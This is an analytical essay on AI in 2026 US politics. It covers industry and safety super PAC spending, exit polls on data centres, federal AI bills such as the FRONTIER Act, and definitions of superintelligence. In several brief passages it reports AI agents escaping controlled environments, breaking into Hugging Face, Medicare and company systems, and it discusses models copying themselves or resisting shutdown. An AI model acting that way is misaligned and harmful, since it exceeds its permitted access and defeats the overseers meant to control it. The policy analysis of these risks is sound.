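Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerrold Nadler, a retiring Democratic congressman. In November 2025 Leading the Future made Bores its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion.

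An early advertisement said the law would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing Bores. Popular Information found the claim about funding inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had also supported.

Bores was then a little-known legislator in a crowded field, nowhere near the front of the race. He used the attack to get attention, and it let him present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. He told Semafor he appreciated that his opponents were "being so direct", and promised to be the biggest obstacle to their "quest for unbridled control".

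Public First then spent heavily to help Bores. In March each network had a poll favourable to its side, and it was unclear whether their first $2.55 million had made any difference, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By the end of the race, Think Big had spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and Jobs and Democracy had spent $15.03 million for him. Two smaller groups had spent about $2.5 million more in his favour by early June. Sledge's lower figure of $21.3 million for the two networks is consistent with an earlier count of Public First's spending.

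Employees of AI companies also gave directly to his campaign. By early June, Transformer had recorded $186,000 from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%, according to HR NEWS (2026). Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about it did not have to choose Bores.

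AI-related groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, although Miller and colleagues write that Big Tech's money "buried" him. Lasher's endorsements and the Bloomberg money are at least as plausible an explanation for Bores's four-point defeat. It is impossible to tell from the result alone whether the attacks cost Bores votes or helped him get as close as he did.

The race gave other legislators little reason to avoid sponsoring AI laws, because the winner also wanted AI safety rules. In November, two sponsors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Politicians could conclude from these races that sponsoring an AI law attracts wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents.

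Leading the Future also lost some donors over its attack on Bores. Brockman dropped his second donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, and its organisers said the industry's attacks had helped.

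### Why both networks avoided close races in November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, so lack of money was not why it stayed out of those races.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Money from AI investors could hurt a candidate more than it helped if the opponent ran an advertisement about it. Spending on safe seats carries less risk, and the winners may be grateful for years.

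A group that wants allies in both parties has another reason to avoid close general elections, because helping one side could decide which party controls Congress. Leading the Future had already annoyed the White House by hiring a Democratic operative. In October 2025 a person described as familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that the hiring was "a slap in the face".

Public First may have had too little cash. Its three super PACs together had about $1.8 million at the end of September, after spending more than half of their candidate budget on Bores. The nonprofit could have given them more, but by 26 October the network had spent only $1.1 million on general elections.

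Leading the Future made one large exception. In mid-October a new affiliate, Building the Future, began running advertisements for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Citation Needed puts the network's total spending on her at $5.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The advertisements were not enough to save Graham's seat, but it was already in danger when the money arrived, so her defeat doesn't show that they backfired.

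### The results

Democrats won the midterms. By 6 November they had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, according to The New Republic, which called the result the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century.

Leading the Future's 41 victories are weak evidence of its influence because most were in safe seats. Gage lists three candidates it supported in competitive general elections, Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, all of whom lost.

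Public First's results split by party. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while four of the Republicans it backed lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida. A national swing to the Democrats would have produced the same pattern even without AI money. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries.

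Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim a combined 11 wins from 11 attempts. But both groups count the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the wins cover only 10 candidates, nine of them Republicans. Groups that attack vulnerable Republicans in a very good year for Democrats will win often, even if their advertisements have no effect. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, is more informative because a swing to the Democrats can't easily explain it, though one race is too few to show that Guardrails caused it.

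Other political spending by technology billionaires was far larger, but it did not prevent Republican losses either. NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's midterm spending at more than $445 million. About half of that went to Texas, where Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races.

### What the exit poll measured

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Gage says the question covered AI as well as data centres. Voters who answered "crucial" backed Democrats by 66% to 31%.

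CNN published the same percentages, and CBS also reported that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters. All three reports probably draw on one poll. In 2025 the research company SSRS ran a single exit poll for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC, as CBS News explained at the time. The 2026 version covered thousands of voters, some at polling places on election day and others in the weeks before, but the size of the sample does not show how people understood the question.

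Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) overstated the result by treating it as evidence that data centres were a "top issue" for a majority. Voters could call any number of issues crucial or major, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. In September's Times/Siena poll, almost nobody had put AI or data centres first.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, claimed the opposite, that AI and data centres had "low salience". He is right that few voters put them first. But nearly a quarter called them crucial when asked, and people who care most about a second or third issue can still decide a close race.

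The 66% to 31% split is also weak evidence that data centres changed votes. A 35-point lead among 23% of voters accounts for about eight points of the Democrats' national margin, but most of those who voted Democratic would probably have done so anyway, since Democrats were already more hostile to data centres. Some may also have decided that data centres mattered because the candidate they already preferred kept talking about them.

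People who oppose data centres do not always vote on that issue. CBS News reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Democrats may have gained a better reputation on AI since September, when neither party had a clear lead on the issue. Hart Research found them 21 points ahead on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). However, the poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group that wanted Democrats to campaign on data centres. It also covered only battleground areas and asked about data centres rather than AI in general. Voters may strongly prefer Democrats on electricity bills and zoning without trusting them more to control superintelligence.

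### Whether AI decided any race

The national swing explains most of the result without reference to AI. CBS News (2026) put Trump's approval at 38% in its early exit polls, and voters were unhappy about the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran. Exit polls also found that voters trusted Democrats more on the economy, foreign policy and health care. A party in that position usually loses seats, regardless of what its opponents say about data centres.

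Ohio offers the best evidence that data centres affected votes. The Senate Republicans' own campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and it had no obvious reason to invent this. Husted had voted for tax breaks for data centre developers, and his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, attacked him for it. Voters who opposed local data centres backed Brown, as did independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad. Many voters will have belonged to more than one of these groups.

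In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa despite promising to stop issuing permits for data centres. Hinojosa called his pause one "in name only". Voters may not have believed him, or they may have rejected him for other reasons. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position on data centres and lost the Senate race.

Jeff Van Drew, a Republican, lost the New Jersey district around Vineland by three points after winning it by 17 in 2024. His opponent, Zack Mullock, had his highest vote share in Cumberland County, where Vineland's data centre is. But Mullock said voters mostly asked him whether he would be "a decent human being", with the cost of living a distant second.

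Comparing how much the vote changed near data centres and elsewhere would give better evidence. If data centres affected how people voted, Republican support should have fallen more since 2024 in precincts near one than in similar precincts further away. The figures that *The Economist* published before the election fit this pattern, but they measured voting intentions. Areas that attract data centres may also differ in other ways, such as how fast they are growing. A study of the results would have to match places on income, past voting and population growth. In Cumberland County, it would need to measure the change from 2024, not just Mullock's share.

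Researchers could run another test using Ohio's local ballot measures, by comparing Husted's losses in towns that voted on data centres with his losses in similar towns that did not. They could also look for precincts where a large majority supported a ban and Husted did no worse than Republicans elsewhere. If there were many such precincts, that would suggest that people used the ballot measure to deal with the data centre and chose a Senate candidate on other grounds.

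The effect of campaign messages is harder to measure after an election. The House Democrats' campaign committee pushed for advertisements about AI and data centres in nearly half of its target districts, though not in Van Drew's. Comparing those districts with the rest would mislead if strategists chose places where the message was already popular. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning voters to see an advertisement about AI, one about the cost of living or neither, and then asking how they intend to vote. Interviewing the same people before and after a company announces a local project would also show whether the project changed their minds or only gave them a new reason for an old preference.

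None of this evidence exists yet for the November vote, but the size of the victory limits how much AI could have changed the result. Based on the count as of 6 November, AI would have had to decide at least 42 House races to give Democrats their majority. In the Senate, it would have had to decide only four, because a Republican vice-president breaks ties. Data centres could plausibly have tipped a few close contests, perhaps including Ohio's, but there is no good evidence that they decided control of either chamber.

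Politicians may act on the simpler story anyway. Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. Some politicians who took that money already disagree with the donors. Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received more than $1 million in support from the same network, wants "federal guardrails".

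## How mobilisation changes the content of AI law

The way campaigners describe a problem often shapes the kind of rule a legislator proposes. A legislator who hears that companies are losing control of their models will think of tests, shutdown powers or a ban, while one who hears about rising electricity bills will write a rule about who pays for power lines, which will not affect the models. Bills of all these kinds were pending in Congress in December 2026, and those closest to passing had little to do with losing control of AI.

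### From complaint to rule

Fear of losing control of AI has produced the widest range of proposals. Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a federal programme to test advanced systems. Marsha Blackburn, another Republican senator, wants a similar programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of loss-of-control incidents, according to her office's summary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several Democratic plans. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Ro Khanna would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until Congress puts safeguards in place.

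These proposals rest on different guesses about whether anyone can control a very powerful system. Testing is useful if some systems will pass. A kill switch works only if the system cannot copy itself elsewhere first. A ban makes sense to people who think no available test is good enough.

Complaints about oligarchs lead to rules on ownership and liability. The tax behind Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund would apply to any AI company with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). That would include firms far smaller than OpenAI. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would instead let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible, and a bill from Lori Trahan would do the same. Liability appeals to both parties because it makes rich companies pay for harm without creating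 a new agency to supervise them. But lawsuits are a poor defence against a catastrophe because courts can act only after the damage.

Neighbours' complaints about data centres lead to local moratoriums and rules on siting and electricity prices. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would force data centres to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner would make them disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency. None of these rules restricts which models a data centre's tenants can train.

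Rivalry with China leads to export controls, which restrict foreign laboratories and leave American ones free to continue.

### Preemption and the state laws

The fight over preemption continued after the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill, and in December Trump issued the order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. In it, he also told officials to draft a national law overriding state rules, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Concern about child safety had turned some Republicans against the freeze, so at least that exemption looks like a concession to them.

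The most important state laws at stake came from California and New York, and Trump's order stopped neither. California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act shortly after Trump's order, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version dropped the rule against releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, so both states ended up with duties to disclose risks and weaker duties to prevent them. Industry lobbying probably contributed to this.

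In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. AP reports that it called on Congress to protect children, prevent surging electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. The administration offered something to critics among parents, neighbours of data centres, artists and conservatives, but it did not address the fear of losing control of AI or propose any restraint on frontier models.

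In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), though states could still have regulated how people use models. Trahan's office said the draft would also affect a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Artists who wanted to know whether a company had trained on their work therefore had as much reason to object as people who feared a catastrophe.

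Unions and safety groups criticised the draft for different reasons. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, rejected any attempt to stop states from protecting workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Software industry associations supported the draft.

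Each later proposal would have taken less power from the states.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in the 2025 budget bill | Most state AI laws, for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | In committee |
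| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws less strict than the federal one | Still being written |

The 2025 vote is the clearest case of opposition changing the outcome. Without that opposition, the freeze would probably have become law with the rest of the budget bill. There is also good evidence that criticism narrowed the June draft. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the bill, in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The November revision is harder to attribute to campaigners, because Democrats had just won both chambers and Trahan needed fewer Republican votes to pass a bill in the House.

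### The June order and the September accord

In May, Trump's allies asked him to make companies get government approval before deploying dangerous models. In June he signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov. The order kept the testing that several companies had already accepted but did not give the government power to refuse a release. Supporters of approval had brought the issue to the president's attention, but he adopted the kind of rule the companies preferred.

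Trump's September accord with the industry was also voluntary. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all signed it. According to AP, it did not rule out future regulation but relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Amodei had called for outside evaluators in an essay that month, and the accord included something close to that, but not the common limits on speed he also wanted.

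Voluntary testing can still be useful because companies can start at once, and government staff may learn how to examine frontier models before Congress gives them the power to restrict them. But a company can withdraw when a test becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic had already declined to give Britain's testing institute one of its models before release.

In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to fast-track the pending bills on AI oversight, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

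### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved the June draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. They began working on the rules before the break-in, but Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, used the incident to argue for the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal yet.

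The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously, with access to the company's unredacted records.

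If these assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend work on the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation.

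The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by helping someone develop certain weapons, acting criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The July break-in caused far less damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control, but the secretary could have stopped the model only by finding that much greater harm was imminent.

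The bill's standard for acceptable safety is permissive. Assessors would ask whether a company had reduced the danger enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected to cure cancer could cite that benefit to justify a considerable chance of disaster. The bill would also prevent every federal official except the commerce secretary from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from conflicting orders, but it would leave those decisions to an official whose department also promotes American business.

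Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would require more incident reporting, add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and let states set stricter rules than Congress. For example, if federal law gave a company a week to report an incident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours.

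### Permits, chips and a new caucus

Measures on electricity costs and federal permitting advanced further in the Senate than measures on frontier safety. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to proceed with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, whose sponsors include the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito. The bill would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect households from costs caused by data centres. The Senate still had to consider amendments and then vote on final passage.

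Permitting legislation usually aims to speed up construction, so anger at data centres may have helped to advance a bill that makes it easier to build the power plants and transmission lines data centres need. A household could reasonably welcome a lower electricity bill as a result, but the change would work against a campaigner who had hoped that expensive electricity would slow AI development.

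The new frontier AI law most likely to pass before the end of 2026 concerned chips. In December 2025 Trump's administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November, after reports that Huang had a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties pushed to add export controls to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so adding a measure to it is a good way to pass one that might not get its own vote.

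The most far-reaching of these provisions came from the AI OVERWATCH Act and would bar Chinese customers from ever buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The Commerce Department had already issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

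This push came much more from a scandal and fear of China than from protests about AI. It also drew attention away from frontier safety, because the outgoing Congress had only a few weeks left and several committees wanted to question Nvidia. But one complaint can sometimes help another, as when Elizabeth Warren used Huang's conduct to argue that technology executives in general could not police themselves.

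In November, House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran chair the caucus, which began with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills, and to find out and tell Congress what happened when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus cannot pass bills or force companies to give it information, but it could still be valuable the next time an agent escapes, because few members of Congress know whom to ask.

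| Measure | Main complaint it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Dangerous models | In force, with voluntary participation |
| September accord | Dangerous models | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control | In committee, under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control, oligarchy | No vote |
| Permitting bill | Electricity costs, slow permits | Advanced in the Senate, final vote pending |
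| Chip export provisions | Rivalry with China | Under negotiation for the defence bill |

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have not decided whether to create special committees on AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because it would reduce their authority. Lawmakers also have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws.

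### Two definitions of superintelligence, applied to a current model

The 23 September text of the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems that could disempower humanity or that exceed human performance "across most domains" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Sanders and Casar's first summary also covered systems that only matched human performance.

Alex Sobel's British bill, drafted by ControlAI, covers systems that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

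An official might apply these definitions to a leading model of late 2026, working as an agent. Such models can solve complex problems in many steps, write software and break into computers. MeriTalk reports that, besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's system accessed four other online services. Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company.

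To apply the American test of human performance, the official would need to list mental tasks and decide which humans to compare the model with. Suppose the list covered 20 domains and the model beat an average adult in 16, an experienced professional in nine (equalling one in another four), and the world's leading experts in two.

Under the 23 September wording, the model is superintelligent if it is compared with an average adult, whom it outperforms in 16 of 20 domains, but not if it is compared with a professional, whom it outperforms in nine. The earlier wording could cover the model even by the professional standard, because counting the four ties would bring the total to 13. The choice of baseline could therefore decide whether a product that millions of people use is legal.

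The official would also have to decide whether to test one copy of the model or a thousand working together, and which tools to give it. A company facing dissolution would have a strong reason to choose the weakest version for the test.

The current model almost certainly does not meet the other American test, the ability to disempower humanity, since hacking five online services is very far from that. No official could safely test the ability directly, so an enforcer would have to measure a model's skills that might contribute to it, such as hacking, designing weapons, copying itself and resisting shutdown. The sponsors also want to restrict some dangerous skills as "precursors", which readers can easily confuse with superintelligence itself. Crowell & Moring list accelerating AI research and getting into secured systems without authorisation among the bill's criteria for superintelligence.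 On that reading, several companies may already have built superintelligence.

Sobel's test needs no human baseline. It also does not require the system to act alone, so it could cover a tool that does such damage only when a hostile state directs it. To enforce the test, officials would need realistic copies of government and military networks. They could have the model attack these copies and record how often it got in, how long it avoided detection, whether defenders regained control and how much harm it could have done.

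A current model could probably get around some government defences. In June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files in Australia's Medicare system, and a similar intrusion in Britain would arguably count as circumventing the government. But the direct effects in Australia were minor and would be hard to call serious damage to national security. So a current model most likely falls outside Sobel's definition, though less clearly than it falls outside the American test of disempowering humanity.

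The American definition is broader for general-purpose models because it includes systems that are very capable but harmless. Sobel's is broader for dangerous specialised systems because damaging one country's security is much easier than disempowering humanity. Only the American bill would ban today's leading models as superintelligence if the baseline is an average adult, and probably neither bill would if it is a leading expert.

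The offences in Sobel's bill might still affect current laboratories. In ControlAI's draft, deliberately letting AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without human approval of each important stage would be punishable by up to life in prison. An inspector could check for this using records of who chose the experiments and who approved them, without having to decide whether anything was superintelligent.

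Computing power is even easier to check, which explains why Sanders and Casar use it for their temporary pause. A high-end Nvidia chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the bill's limit of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is ten times higher, in about 290 days. Inspectors could check these figures against the number of chips and the electricity they used. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods could let a company build a more dangerous model with less of it.

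A vague definition matters less when the consequences are mild. Hawley's bill also refers to systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, but it uses the idea to decide what a testing programme should look for. An official who gets this wrong wastes some time on a test, whereas the same mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill could help send someone to prison for up to 20 years.

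Trump added to the confusion on 22 September by saying that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. A court would still use the definition in the law, but a voter could easily conclude that Sanders wanted to ban ordinary chatbots.

### Whether pressure produces bad law

Critics of popular pressure can point to several of these bills. Sanders and Casar centred a criminal law on a term with no agreed meaning, and the response to a frightening summer included a non-binding accord. Politicians who want to look active may prefer a bold announcement to months of work on definitions. By December, lawmakers had produced many ideas, but AP found no clear consensus on which could form a final law.

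Sanders and Casar could fix some of this with better drafting, by naming a human baseline and a set of tests, or by using measurable precursors for everything except the most extreme cases. Their bill is a first draft with no prospect of passing soon, and the FRONTIER Act improved after people criticised an earlier version. The voluntary measures are also weak evidence against mobilisation, because many campaigners had asked for binding rules and Trump refused.

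The opposite view is that companies and their allies will block any binding rules unless voters frighten legislators. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she had become more optimistic about federal law because the public was more engaged and several states had acted. Trump's response to the May letter also fits this view, since a few dozen supporters who didn't threaten to withdraw their votes got only a voluntary order.

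But some binding rules have advanced without a mass movement against frontier AI. Newsom signed SB 53 almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened its chip rule during a scandal about China. Determined legislators, identifiable victims or a national security scare can sometimes be enough to advance a rule without a large campaign.

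Political pressure has been most useful in protecting laws that specialists had already written. SB 53 did not come from a street protest, but a ten-year federal freeze could have made it unenforceable. Hendrix, citing lawyers at DLA Piper, notes that the June draft's rules for frontier developers appear to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois. The opponents of the freeze therefore helped preserve a model for federal law as well as the states' power to legislate.

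Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster in the next Congress, so pressure on Democrats alone will not be enough to pass an AI bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework. That would improve their chances of passing a law on children or electricity costs, but supporters of binding limits on frontier models would have to get those limits added.

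## Whether mobilisation makes AI governance more legitimate

When a law passes, people who opposed it still have to follow it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a company to open its records to assessors it might distrust. No government can police everyone all the time, so it relies on most people complying voluntarily. Scharpf (2009) argued that such compliance depends on a shared belief that the government has a right to decide. Popular pressure can strengthen or damage that belief.

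### Input, output and throughput

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf took two standards of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy means that binding decisions come from the real preferences of the people who must obey them. Output legitimacy means that decisions serve those people's common interest, usually by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot. Output legitimacy also requires limits on power, such as rights and independent courts, so that a majority cannot exploit everyone else.

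Vivien Schmidt of Boston University thought this left out what happens between the demand and the decision. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she called the missing standard throughput, or government with the people. It covers whether the process works, whether outsiders can see it, whether affected groups can take part and whether officials answer for what they do. A protest outside a ministry counts as input, while regular consultation by the ministry counts as throughput.

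Input and output legitimacy can partly make up for each other. People may accept a central bank they did not elect if it keeps prices stable. Good throughput, meaning careful procedure, rarely leads people to accept a bad result, but corruption or bias in the process can discredit a decision that is both popular and effective.

Scharpf argued that majority rule is justified only if the majority takes some account of the minority's welfare. A majority that voted to halt data centre construction would therefore owe some consideration to the electricians who lost work, even if it had the legal right to outvote them.

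### What public conflict does to a decision

Political scientists use "politicisation" to mean opening a matter to public choice. According to Zürn's *Politicization compared* (2019), an issue becomes more politicised as it grows more salient, draws in more people and divides them more sharply. AI met these criteria unevenly in 2026. Many more people took part, but few voters ranked AI as their top issue, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans still held fairly similar views.

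Much of the research is about the European Union. For decades, voters mostly let their leaders pursue integration. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that referendums and elections had replaced this "permissive consensus" with a "constraining dissensus". Once an issue reaches mass politics, parties can appeal to national identity, and leaders become afraid to compromise.

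The euro crisis shows the harm that political mobilisation can do. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) describes northern governments that feared their own voters while nationalist parties presented the crisis as a contest between nations. The rescue measures came late, solved only part of the problem and left north and south worse off than they needed to be. A treaty on frontier AI could also come late and solve only part of the problem. In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News reported.

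Michael Zürn is more hopeful. He regards public conflict as necessary but not sufficient for making international institutions democratic, and cites evidence that EU bodies responded better to the public when more people were watching. In his account, conflict returns because parliaments lost important decisions to courts, central banks and international organisations over several decades, and people eventually objected. AI companies are a more extreme case, because a central bank at least has a legal mandate, whereas no parliament asked OpenAI to decide how much risk of disaster is acceptable.

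These findings are compatible, since public attention can make an agreement both fairer and harder to reach. The effect of deadlock also depends on where it happens. Campaigners who want to slow AI down can gain from deadlock at a zoning board in Ohio, where it can stop a builder, but lose from deadlock in Congress, which leaves companies free to train the next model.

### Who gains a say

The clearest democratic gain is local. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI data centre and the lack of public oversight. They wanted a say in whether such a site was built near them, and cleaner air if it was. More than half of the ballot measures in November began with citizens' petitions, so residents put those measures on the ballot as well as voting on them.

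Scharpf's work on capital and taxes suggests another reason why this matters. When companies can move and residents cannot, governments compete for the companies and shift costs onto the residents. Data centre developers are in much the same position before construction starts, since they can ask one county for a tax break and threaten to build in the next. That threat is weaker when both counties have organised opponents.

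Frontier risk raises the same problem on a larger scale, because everyone would suffer from a loss of control and almost nobody chose to take the risk. Campaigns also make it harder for executives and officials to settle the terms by themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that, on the day of the September accord, Trump said company leaders had agreed to give local schools more money or reduce energy costs to calm opposition to data centres. They would have had little reason to offer this without the protests. But the protesters were not at the lunch, and they might have asked for something else if they had been.

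### Objections to popular pressure

Organised groups often win because most other people are too busy to oppose them. The neighbours of a planned data centre know that it affects them, but people who might one day benefit from a drug designed with its computers don't know who they are, so a small, angry group could block something most people would want.

The best reply is that the industry is an even smaller group with far more money. A campaign group quoted by Capital B estimates that companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 in November, though the group has an interest in the figure. In Trenton, Ohio, one organiser said her side had spent $3,800, according to WCPO's *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (2026). Her side won about 80% of the vote. Campaigners who say AI is moving too fast also agree with most of the public, though those who want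 a permanent ban on superintelligence have a weaker claim to speak for a majority.

Critics also object that some groups depend on a few donors. Humans First, for example, began with a loan from the Center for AI Safety. But paying organisers cannot make four out of five people in an Ohio town vote for a limit. The objection is stronger against groups that lobby legislators directly, because no public vote tests whether anyone agrees with them. Requiring groups to disclose large donations would help in both cases, and the same rule should apply to the companies' own political groups.

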